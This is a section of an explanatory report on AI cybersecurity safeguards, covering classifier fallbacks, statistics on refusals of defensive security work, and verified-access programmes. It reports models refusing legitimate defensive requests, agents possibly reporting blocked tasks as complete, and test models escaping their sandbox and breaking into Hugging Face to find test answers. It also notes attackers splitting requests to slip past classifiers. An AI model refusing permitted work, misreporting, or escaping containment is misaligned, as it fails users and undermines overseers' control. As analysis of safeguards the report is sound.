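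### How much ability the classifiers remove

The figures below, from Anthropic's June system card, compare Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 in more detail, both without safeguards. Opus 4.8's score again stands in for that of Fable 5 with fallback. The rows are ordered roughly from causing a crash to completing an attack.

| Task | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 (stand-in for Fable 5) | Opus 4.8's score as a share of Mythos 5's |
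|---|---|---|---|
| Cause any crash, given a description of a flaw (CyberGym) | 99.4% | 95.7% | 96% |
| Reproduce the described flaw (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% | 93% |
| Find a flaw that causes a crash, without hints (OSS-Fuzz) | 80.0% | 61.5% | 77% |
| Use such a flaw to write to memory (OSS-Fuzz) | 32.4% | 18.2% | 56% |
| Complete the stages of a Chrome exploit (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% | 51% |
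| Turn a known crash into a full exploit (Firefox 147) | 88.4% | 8.8% | 10% |

If the later figure of 38.5% for Opus 4.8's crashes on OSS-Fuzz is correct, the share in the third row falls from 77% to 48%.

ExploitBench divides the work of exploitation into 16 checkpoints, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code inside the browser's engine. Mythos 5 passed 10.75 of them on average and Opus 4.8 passed 5.56. The percentages in the table are the average share of checkpoints each model reached across three tries, not the share of exploits it completed. Opus 4.8 scored 40% but completed only 2 exploits in 410 runs.

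On the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 often gained control of a register, a small store where a processor keeps values it is working on. This is a serious step towards taking over a program, but Opus 4.8 rarely went on to run its own code. Later results show a similar gap for Opus 5, which got at least as far as register control in 87.2% of attempts, close to Mythos 5's 90.0%, but finished the exploit in 52.4%.

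The classifiers therefore restrict the model most at the last step, which is usually the one that matters to an attacker, who can't steal anything with a crash alone. Defenders can often do without that step. The shop's engineer needs to know that the check is missing and how to repair it, and Opus 4.8 can help with both.

The small differences at the top of the table may be misleading, because even a much better model can gain only a few points before reaching 100%. Mythos 5 failed to cause any crash in 0.6% of the CyberGym tasks, and Opus 4.8 failed in 4.3%, about seven times as many. Anthropic dropped CyberGym from its September system card because the benchmark was saturated.

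Opus 4.8 may also be an imperfect stand-in. On ExploitBench, Fable 5, the stronger model, worked for an average of 27 turns before a request was flagged. Since a fallback model normally receives the conversation so far, Opus 4.8 could take over a task that Fable 5 had already advanced. Fable 5 made no measurable progress in Anthropic's launch tests when flagged requests were blocked outright, which suggests that the early turns didn't get it far. But a good plan or a correct diagnosis of the crash might help Opus 4.8 even if it earned no points. Running the tests with fallback switched on would settle this.

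In any case, these are results for users who make no attempt to evade the classifiers.

Fable 5.1 also falls back to Opus 4.8 for security requests, but the model beneath it, Mythos 5.1, is stronger than the one beneath Fable 5. Mythos 5.1 completed 245 of 250 Firefox exploits, or 98.0%, and 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench. Opus 4.8's score on the Firefox test remained 8.8%, so the gap between the underlying model and the fallback grew from 79.6 to 89.2 percentage points. The classifiers therefore removed more ability from Fable 5.1 than from Fable 5, although Anthropic designed them to block the same work apart from searches in source code.

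That exception limits Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on security tasks. Anthropic says this is because the classifiers fired consistently on all its tests, but all four tests in that chapter require the model to build an exploit or part of one. A user who only wants to find flaws in source code is supposed to get Fable 5.1 itself, and so should have nearly all of Mythos 5.1's ability at this task.

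Anthropic's November product page gives security scores for Mythos 5.2 but none for Opus 4.8 or for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on, so it does not provide such a comparison for Fable 5.2. Mythos 5.2 scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on both of the page's security tests, rising from 78.3% to 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery. Flagged requests still go to Opus 4.8, so the classifiers probably remove more security capability than before.

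The classifiers can also lower scores on work unrelated to security. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the security safeguards interrupted tasks with no security content. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a related test of scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 75.3%. The tests differ, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the classifiers became more accurate.

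### When the fallback model is good at security

Sending a request that the classifiers have flagged as dangerous to a fallback model makes sense if that model is also sold separately, as Opus 4.8 is. An attacker who wants help from Opus 4.8 can select it directly, so getting it as a fallback adds nothing. In the formula, A is already at least as high as Opus 4.8's success rate. Blocking the request outright would not lower A, and it would leave honest users without an answer.

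This only works if the fallback has the same safeguards as the product on sale. Opus 4.8 has its own classifiers, which are less strict than Fable 5's. When Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get various models to complete short hacking tasks, the attacker succeeded at 57% of them with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen tasks that its older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete. For tasks at that level, strict classifiers on Fable 5 do little to stop an attacker who is willing to use Opus 4.8, but they do restrict access to abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

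The choice of fallback model therefore determines how much security capability still needs safeguards. In June, Anthropic described the fallback as its most recent Opus model. Opus 5 came out in July, but Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 still sent security requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 does send flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

The Firefox results suggest why Fable 5.1 hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8 rather than Opus 5. Without safeguards, Opus 5 wrote full exploits in 52.4% of attempts, about six times the rate of Opus 4.8. If Fable 5.1 fell back to an unguarded Opus 5, the difference from Mythos 5.1 would shrink from 89.2 points to 45.6. But Anthropic says Opus 5 has the same safeguards as Fable 5, except for the permission to look for flaws in source code. Those safeguards would flag most exploit requests again, and the user would get a block or another fallback. Opus 4.8 can answer more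 of these requests because it is weak enough at exploitation for Anthropic to guard it less strictly.

Rerouting requests to an older model hurts honest users. When a classifier wrongly flags an ordinary programming request, the user gets an answer from a model that Anthropic has since replaced instead of the best one available. Each new version of Fable makes a false alarm worse for the user, who may eventually find the older model's answer little better than a refusal.

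A fallback model that is very good at programming but bad at exploiting security flaws would solve the problem, but leaving security tasks out of training was not enough to make Opus 5 such a model. A company could also give the fallback model stricter classifiers than it has as a separate product. But one classifier has already flagged any request that reaches the fallback model, so stricter classifiers would mostly block these requests instead of letting the model answer them.

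## How much legitimate security work is stopped

Anthropic says Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Security workers may account for only a small part of the traffic, so this figure doesn't show much about how often the safeguards trigger for them.

### From the average user to the security worker

Let s be the share of sessions that are security work, r the share of those sessions in which the safeguards trigger, and o the share of all other sessions in which they do. The overall rate is

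sr + (1 − s)o.

If 2% of sessions are security work and the safeguards trigger in 90% of those sessions, security work adds 1.8 percentage points (0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018) to the overall trigger rate. The overall rate could stay well under 5% even if nearly every security worker encountered a block.

If the safeguards trigger in under 5% of all sessions, the rate for security sessions must be below 5% divided by their share of the total. If a tenth of all sessions were security work, the safeguards would trigger in fewer than half of those. If the share is a twentieth or less, the overall figure sets no useful limit on the rate for security work. Anthropic doesn't give the share with its figure. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a software company's advice to its customers, makes the same objection that security teams are not a representative sample of sessions.

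Similar refusals occurred in medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusal rates well above 5% on sets of medical questions. In one set, the cases Fable 5 refused most often were ordinary presentations of inherited metabolic diseases. In another, it refused anatomy, physiology and pharmacology questions typical of medical school exams. None of these resemble the dangerous biology that Anthropic says its classifier is for. The researchers could not tell from outside whether the classifier or something else caused the refusals, but either way the published average was a poor guide to how often a doctor's questions would be refused.

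A count of false positives would also miss some of the lost work, because Anthropic blocks penetration testing and exploit development on purpose. These blocks aren't errors by Anthropic's standard, so the false positive rate could be low even if people who test systems for a living lose a lot of the model's help. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it understood the extra blocks from its safety margin would frustrate users.

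### A contest in which every request was defensive

A more direct approach is to collect only legitimate requests and count how many a model refuses. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) did this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* uses 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students wrote the requests while under attack, and all the requests were for help with the defence.

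The researchers tested three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. The results are out of date, but they are still the most detailed account of which defensive requests models refuse. The researchers searched the answers for typical refusal phrases and counted flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and answers too vague to act on.

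By this broad count, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate depended heavily on the task. No model refused to analyse a log, but they refused 18.9% of requests about responding to an incident, 22.7% about assessing vulnerabilities and 34.3% about analysing malware. The highest rate, 43.8%, was for system hardening, the clearly defensive task of closing off the ways into a computer before someone uses them.

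The models refused 30.5% of requests containing attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The overall refusal rate was only 12.2%, so no more than about 5% of the requests can have contained this vocabulary, and they account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. Students who avoided these words would still have run into most of the other refusals.

The researchers also trained programs to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored each program by how often it ranked a refused request above an answered one. Guessing would score 0.5. A program that used only attack vocabulary and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. The models therefore seem to have refused requests whose overall meaning resembled that of harmful ones. A request to remove an attacker's hidden access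 has a lot in common with a request to install it, however it is worded.

Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned the contest or their role as defenders, against 11.6% of other requests. Campbell and colleagues suggest that such statements mark a request as sensitive, or that models had learned to associate them with jailbreaks, since attackers make the same claims. A simpler explanation is that students mentioned permission mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous.

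To separate these explanations, the researchers removed the statements and tried the same tasks again, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is decent evidence, but they describe the step as rephrasing the refused requests. If the answered requests kept their original results, the rate could only go down, and some of the fall would be ordinary variation between attempts. The study's most striking number, a 50.0% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, deserves less weight because the published percentages imply that only about ten requests had both.

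In Anthropic's tests inside Claude Code, the newer models Mythos 5 and Opus 5 helped with nearly all permitted security requests, and some recent models accept claims of authorisation rather too easily. At least on Anthropic's own set of requests, the trained refusals that held up the students now seldom block legitimate work. A classifier is now more likely than a trained refusal to stop such work.

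### Blocks on newer models

*MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents discover vulnerabilities, also counts provider-side blocks. Claude Code met at least one block in 24 of 96 runs (25.0%) with Opus 4.8 and in 42 of 99 runs (42.4%) with Opus 5. The paper reports no refusals in 276 runs of OpenCode, another coding harness, with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

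The higher block rate for Opus 5 fits its stricter safeguards, but it is still surprising because Anthropic permits Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code. The benchmark scores a run by whether an executable probe triggers the flaw, so some runs may have moved from finding a flaw to exploiting it, which Anthropic restricts. Other runs may have involved compiled software, and some blocks may have been mistakes.

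The 42.4% is the share of runs interrupted by at least one block. A block didn't always end the run, and the two Claude agents together met 86 blocks in 66 runs. The chance of a block at any single step could be much lower than 42.4%. If a run took 100 steps, to pick a round number, and each step had the same independent chance of a block, a chance of about 0.55% per step would be enough to interrupt 42.4% of the runs. A classifier that is right on more than 99% of steps can therefore still interrupt a large share of long tasks.

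Refusals of legitimate security work matter more as people hand whole jobs to agents. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused question or do the work by hand, while an agent may fail silently and even report the task as complete. If that happened while an agent was fixing a security hole, the hole would stay open without anyone knowing.

Kelly, writing on the blog of the software company Waxell, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench, a test of general command-line tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards therefore kept Fable from completing roughly one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos completed. The loss is presumably larger on security tasks, since the classifiers are meant to catch those.

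### Judging a request by its content

If a model takes a user's explanation into account, the wording of that explanation can matter more than the task. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models. The example uses two requests to search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords, download them, and delete the activity logs. Only the introductory words differed, but three leading models refused one version and complied with the other.

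A safeguard that relies on the stated purpose of a request stops attackers who admit what they are doing and helps those who lie. It can also stop an honest defender who explains the work clumsily. Linder and colleagues propose ignoring the stated purpose and rating what the request would accomplish. They asked security experts to label a collection of requests, looked for pairs that seemed alike but deserved different answers, and adjusted the categories until they separated such pairs, which left five properties.

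| Property | What it measures | Rating of the password-search example |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Moderate |
| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer supplies | Low to moderate |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve a system's security | Limited |
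| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users need this | Low |

Technical complexity raises both the risk and the benefit of answering, because an expert answer is more useful to an unskilled attacker and also to a small company without a security specialist. Expected frequency is the closest thing in the scheme to a judgement of intent. Deleting the logs is unusual in honest work, so a request that includes it deserves suspicion whatever the user says.

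The researchers divide offensive contribution into four levels and illustrate them with one piece of private code. Checking the code for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack, and scanning it for common vulnerabilities contributes a little. Writing an exploit for any vulnerability found does the main technical work of an attack. Finding targets on the internet and running the exploit against them automates nearly the whole attack.

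By these standards, the shop engineer's question about invoices should get an answer, because it contributes little to an attack, could prevent a serious leak, and is one that programmers ought to ask often. The penetration tester's script would contribute much more to an attack, and the scheme can't distinguish it from the thief's script, which would get the same ratings. The scheme can reduce needless blocks on ordinary defence, but a company that wants to help the tester and not the thief still has to find out who is asking.

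Linder and colleagues don't say where a company should draw the line, which they think depends on how much risk it will accept. They acknowledge that an attacker can split a job into small requests that each seem harmless, so a company would also need to watch for patterns across requests. The ratings are expert judgements, which a classifier would have to reproduce on millions of requests, and it would make some errors.

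Even so, the scheme distinguishes what a request contains from what the answer would do. A defender may need to show the model a page of malicious commands and ask which of them worked. That request contains harmful material, but the answer might be a list of machines to repair.

### Why defenders ask for exploits

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an angry blog post from November by an engineer who had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product the engineer works on. The tool found an oversight that needed one changed line. The engineer told it to go ahead, and then the safeguards stopped it. Anthropic classes the repair of a known flaw as benign, so this was presumably a false positive even by the company's own rules.

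The engineer, techtipsy, also describes a need that is harder to accommodate. When someone publishes a proof of concept for a flaw in widely used software, the engineer has to find out whether an attacker could adapt it to the engineer's own service. If the published code fails when run unchanged, the service may be safe, or it may only keep its files in a different place. To tell which, someone has to adapt the attack and try it, which is also what an attacker would do next. According to techtipsy, Claude declines to help and points to an older model, which still resists.

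Working exploits also help defenders decide what to repair first. Automated searches produce long lists of possible flaws, many of which can't do much harm. On OSS-Fuzz, for example, Mythos 5 caused a crash far more often than it managed to write to memory. A team with a hundred crashes and time to repair ten could start with those that a working exploit has shown to be dangerous, though a failed attempt to exploit the others doesn't rule out that they are dangerous too.

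A cautious team can do without an exploit by installing every patch as soon as it appears. Defenders need one most when a repair is expensive or risky, for example because it would take a hospital's systems offline, and someone has to show that the danger justifies the repair.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case of blocked defensive work is the investigation at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, after OpenAI's models attacked the company in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, on a test called ExploitGym. It had reduced their refusals and left out its usual classifiers to measure the most the models could do.

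Inside the sandbox, the models could install software packages only through Artifactory, a program that passes them on from outside. They found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, worked their way to a machine with internet access, and guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that in the attack that followed, a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in how the company processes uploads and ran code on one of its machines. The intruder then collected credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and spread to several internal clusters of computers over a weekend.

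The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI came forward on July 21.

Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out suspicious signals, had detected the intrusion. The team then had to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Most of the intruder's actions had failed, and some of the activity was a decoy. The team needed to identify the actions that had succeeded to know which credentials to replace and which machines to rebuild.

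The team first sent the log to leading commercial models through their APIs. The log included real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the channels the intruder used to control its programs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face didn't name the providers at first, but did in its later technical report. Forlini writes that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work".

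Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own computers. The team used it to reconstruct the attack in hours, rather than the days it would normally have expected. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

For a few days in July, the attacking models worked without safeguards while the safeguards on other companies' models hindered the investigation. The developer Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts software security. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former adviser on AI, said the guardrails had "actually impaired defensive security".

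The classifiers' mistake is understandable, though, because an attacker whose break-in has stalled could submit a similar log and ask which steps had worked. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, notes that a model able to explain an exploit to a researcher could also help an attacker improve it. Such requests are more useful to a defender, who wants to reconstruct a past attack, than to an attacker, who usually knows what the commands were for. That is a reason to allow them more often, even though they aren't harmless.

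The size of Hugging Face's loss is also less clear than the headlines suggest. By the measure F − max(P, A), the loss is the difference between an unrestricted commercial model and GLM-5.2, which was good enough to finish the job. *The safety penalty*, an article by Cisco's security research group Talos, says the switch delayed the response. Neither the article nor the disclosure gives the length of the delay.

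Talos is more worried about other organisations. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it had the computers and expertise to switch during an emergency. Most organisations have neither. By the yardstick, A is much lower for them, and the same block would disrupt their work far more.

Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, advises companies to test a capable open-weight model before they need one. He doesn't consider a procedure for requesting exceptions from a provider to be a fallback. DeGrazia, in *When Frontier Models Say No*, agrees that investigators should have a local model ready, because commercial providers design their restrictions for average users, not for analysts who examine attack data. But DeGrazia, who teaches a SANS course on local models, doesn't recommend relying only on them, since a commercial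 model is sometimes the better tool.

### Whether a guarded model is still worth having

Sacks concluded that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Hugging Face did not go that far. It wrote in its disclosure that the episode "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised having another model ready. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini more bluntly that responders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code in the middle of an incident. Delangue has a stake in the question because his company depends on open models, but his complaint is fair.

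How much the safeguards hinder defenders depends largely on what defenders would have if the guarded product didn't exist. The guarded Fable 5 is clearly worse for security work than an unguarded one, but Anthropic was not offering an unguarded one to the public. In June the US government even used export controls to block the guarded version for a time after reports of a jailbreak. The realistic alternative may have been a weaker model for everything. With the guarded product, the shop's engineer gets the strongest model for reading code, writing repairs and whatever else passes the classifiers, and a weaker one for the rest. As long as switching is easy, this is at least as good as using the weaker model for everything.

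Switching models after a block is easy when Fable 5 hands the request to Opus 4.8 and the answer arrives a moment later. It is harder when an agent stops in the middle of the night, or when a team has built its procedures around one provider and discovers the block during an attack. Opus 4.8 can also refuse, as the Hugging Face team found with Anthropic's Opus models. Talos suggests a gateway that detects refusals and automatically sends the same request to a model the company controls, which would turn many of these failures into short delays.

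The argument also weakens as other models improve. Talos contends that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability that once made the guardrails worth tolerating. If a defender can get nearly the same help without interruptions, the guarded model's advantage on ordinary tasks has to outweigh the growing nuisance of being interrupted.

The security researcher Saxe (2026) raises a broader objection in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, arguing that companies should make strong security abilities widely available in their hosted models and rely on monitoring, abuse detection and quick responses. Saxe argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before releasing it. Saxe adds that skilled attackers gain less from AI because they can already break into almost any organisation by traditional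 means, and that they are unlikely to rely on a hosted model whose provider watches for abuse. If this is right, blocks on hosted models mostly affect defenders.

The argument is weakest in its assumption about where attackers would go. They may avoid hosted models partly because these models block them, and if so, removing the blocks would bring some of them back. Saxe would keep the monitoring, which deters people who fear losing their accounts or being identified, but it is less effective against someone with a stolen account who needs only one working exploit. Conclusions about skilled teams may also not apply to unskilled attackers, who have the most to gain from a model that does the difficult part for them.

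### Tuning the classifiers

Some of the lost work can be recovered without helping attackers much. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, and that users would see far fewer when asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolbook biology. Such a large cut less than two months after Fable 5's release suggests that most of the original biology fallbacks were avoidable.

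The update did nothing for security workers, but it would have lowered the average fallback rate across sessions. If biology fallbacks had made up 2 percentage points of that rate (a hypothetical figure), the update would have cut the rate by 1.7 points without reducing the number of security blocks.

Security safeguards may be harder to tune than biology safeguards. A better classifier can learn to tell a question about a blood test from a request to make a virus more dangerous, because the two have little in common, but it can't tell an engineer from a thief when both send the same request. Anthropic's biggest concession to defenders, permission to look for flaws in source code, was therefore a change of policy rather than an improvement to the classifier.

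Anthropic also expected fewer false positives from Fable 5.1. Kelly cautions that when safeguards fire less often, they also screen less often. That need not be a loss if the classifier has become more accurate, but customers can't tell from a drop in interruptions whether it has.

It is unclear whether Fable 5.2 interrupts security work less often. It came out ten days before techtipsy's complaint, but techtipsy may have been using another model. Talos advises security teams to record their refusal rates. If they also recorded the type of task and whether it was eventually finished, their records would give a much better estimate of r than an average over everyone's sessions.

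## Fewer restrictions for verified users

When a provider can't tell a shop's penetration tester from a thief by their requests, it can ask who they are and whether they have permission to test the system. OpenAI and Anthropic do this through application programmes and loosen their safeguards for the people and organisations they approve.

OpenAI announced its programme in February in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April, it wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that risk depends on the user as well as the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities.

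If verified users send fewer harmful requests, a larger share of the alarms they trigger will be false. In the earlier invented example, a classifier flagged 10% of harmless requests, and about one in 102 alarms was correct. If only 5 of every 100,000 requests from approved users are harmful, instead of 100, about one in 2,000 alarms is correct. Switching the classifier off for these users would let through five more harmful requests per 100,000 and stop it from flagging about 10,000 harmless ones. That is worthwhile unless the five are very damaging, which is possible because approved users get help that the public doesn't.

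### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak and offers two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks. According to OpenAI's help page, to apply for Blue as an individual, the shop's engineer must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. The engineer registers two secure ways of signing in, at least one of them a physical security key, and OpenAI disables sign-in by password, email code and text message. The engineer then has an identity check.

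Completing these steps doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different process for companies. A company fills in a form, and the identity-checking firm Persona contacts it to verify the business. OpenAI then makes its own checks and decides whether the company gets Blue, Red or both.

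Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables it for particular staff or projects, and Codex users must also turn on a setting before making a request. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. Under OpenAI's policy, even dual-use work counts as abuse if the user lacks permission for it.

### Applying to Anthropic

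Anthropic has three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. To apply for Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes the security work. A company gives its legal name, address and registration number, and declares that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives a two-day target for the decision.

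The shop's penetration tester would need Red Team Access, which only organisations can get. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent client reference or test report. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile.

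Even then, the tester couldn't use the model on the shop's website, because approval covers only the firm's own code and systems. Work for clients needs a further approval, which is meant to take about a week. The firm's staff must operate the model and review its results, and the client may receive only the finished work.

Some requests remain off limits in every tier, including extortion, attacks that overload a service, and mass destruction of data. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email from September, before the company introduced the tiers, lists different restrictions. It says that basic penetration testing would no longer be blocked by default, but that ransomware and mass data exfiltration (copying large amounts of data out of a system) would be. The tester's script for saving every customer's details might well have fallen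 under the exfiltration ban, though a demonstration on a few test accounts probably would not have.

### The tiers in December 2026

| Tier | Who can get it | Models with looser safeguards | Intended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | Any customer | None | Code review, repairs, planning defences |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol | Sorting and checking vulnerabilities, malware analysis, incident response |
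| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6 Cyber; general models including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol; GPT-6 Cyber with a further approval | Penetration testing, red-teaming, exploit development |
| Anthropic, unverified | Any customer | None | Code review, repairing known flaws, sorting alerts |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Mythos 5.2, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real |
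| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | The same four | Penetration testing, red-teaming, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | The same four | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques |

Anthropic's verified tiers offer the same models with different safeguards. OpenAI's tiers differ in both models and safeguards, but Blue users still get the standard safeguards on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

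Specialized Access succeeds Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the aim was to let defenders of critical software find and repair flaws before similar models became widely available or reached criminals. Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without a new review for current models. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new applicant to this tier. A company doesn't qualify just by running a power grid, since most such companies need help with defence and can get it through Defense Access.

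Access to the Mythos models has widened a great deal since April. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid plan can now apply to use Mythos 5.2, the strongest of them. The classifiers are still supposed to keep that researcher from developing exploits, so some of the restrictions in Fable also apply to Defense Access users.

### Lifting a filter and retraining a model

OpenAI loosens its safeguards in two ways. One is to lift checks without changing the model, as it does for its Blue product. *Daybreak Blue* describes the product as an alias for the company's flagship general-purpose models and lists GPT-5.6 Sol as the default.

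In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. It is a separate model, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-5.4 (training it further) to refuse legitimate security work less often. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can remove refusals the model learned in training, whereas removing a classifier leaves them in place.

OpenAI measured the difference in August with a test of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model went along with them:

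| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Lifting the outer checks made almost no difference here, because the model refused nearly everything by itself. But Blue is meant for less dangerous work, where lifting them can matter a lot. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for a proof of concept for a published flaw. The standard product flags or declines the request, while GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes and tests the code. When the user then asks to try it on a live website, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and GPT-5.5-Cyber proceeds.

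The request in that example contains no evidence that the user has permission to attack the website. OpenAI has checked the user's identity, and the user has promised to work only with permission, but the model can't verify that they have it for this website. Verification is therefore much better evidence of a user's identity than of their authority to attack a given target.

A model retrained to refuse less may also become more skilled, but the two effects are hard to separate. OpenAI said that GPT-5.4-Cyber enabled new work on compiled software, but not how much of this came from new skill and how much from fewer refusals. It described the first GPT-5.5-Cyber as mainly more permissive. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that an updated version in June reproduced 85.6% of the software flaws in the CyberGym benchmark, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.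 Some of that 3.8-point gain could come from fewer refusals.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber both to refuse less and to be better at finding unknown flaws and building exploits. OpenAI's own post lists two tests on which GPT-5.6 Sol did better, although Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* states that the Cyber model beat OpenAI's other models at every task. One was a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, where OpenAI attributes the result to the Cyber model's shorter reports, and the other was ExploitBench in the standard setting. The specialised model may be no improvement for a defender whose requests GPT-5.6 Sol already answers.

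Retraining also leaves the company with a second model to test and protect. OpenAI had to assess GPT-5.6-Cyber's dangerous abilities separately, and placed it in the same risk category as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who stole the Cyber model's weights would have few refusals left to train away.

Neither method makes the model more trustworthy. OpenAI warns that a model with reduced safeguards can do harm by misbehaving as well as by being misused. The Hugging Face attack was an example of such misbehaviour. OpenAI advises approved customers to run these models in isolated environments and to have risky actions reviewed automatically. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, says the customer's own network also has to limit what an agent can reach.

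### What an account's history can reveal

Both companies still monitor approved accounts. Anthropic requires customers in its programme to let it keep their data to look for misuse and, by default, to let its staff review automated warnings. Its programme page doesn't state how long Anthropic keeps the data.

A stored history shows patterns that no single request contains. Suppose the thief got Defense Access by claiming to maintain an open-source library. On Monday the thief asks how the shop's invoice page works, on Wednesday whether a certain flaw in it is real, and the next week how the shop's monitoring would record a visitor who opens many invoices. A classifier might pass each question because defenders ordinarily ask such things. A reviewer who reads all three can see that they concern one target and have nothing to do with the library. Anthropic's September email limits approval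 to the uses the applicant described, so a reviewer can compare the history with those uses.

Records also help after an attack. If investigators recover the script that stole the shop's invoices, the provider can search for the conversation that produced it, close the account and look for other accounts that made similar requests. This works only while the records exist. If the provider deletes them after 30 days and the shop discovers the theft after six weeks, there may be nothing left to find.

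None of this prevents the first theft, because the thief can use an exploit within minutes of getting it, but it does limit how long the thief can continue. Someone who uses the monitored model for only part of the work, and a model on their own computer for the rest, also leaves much less evidence.

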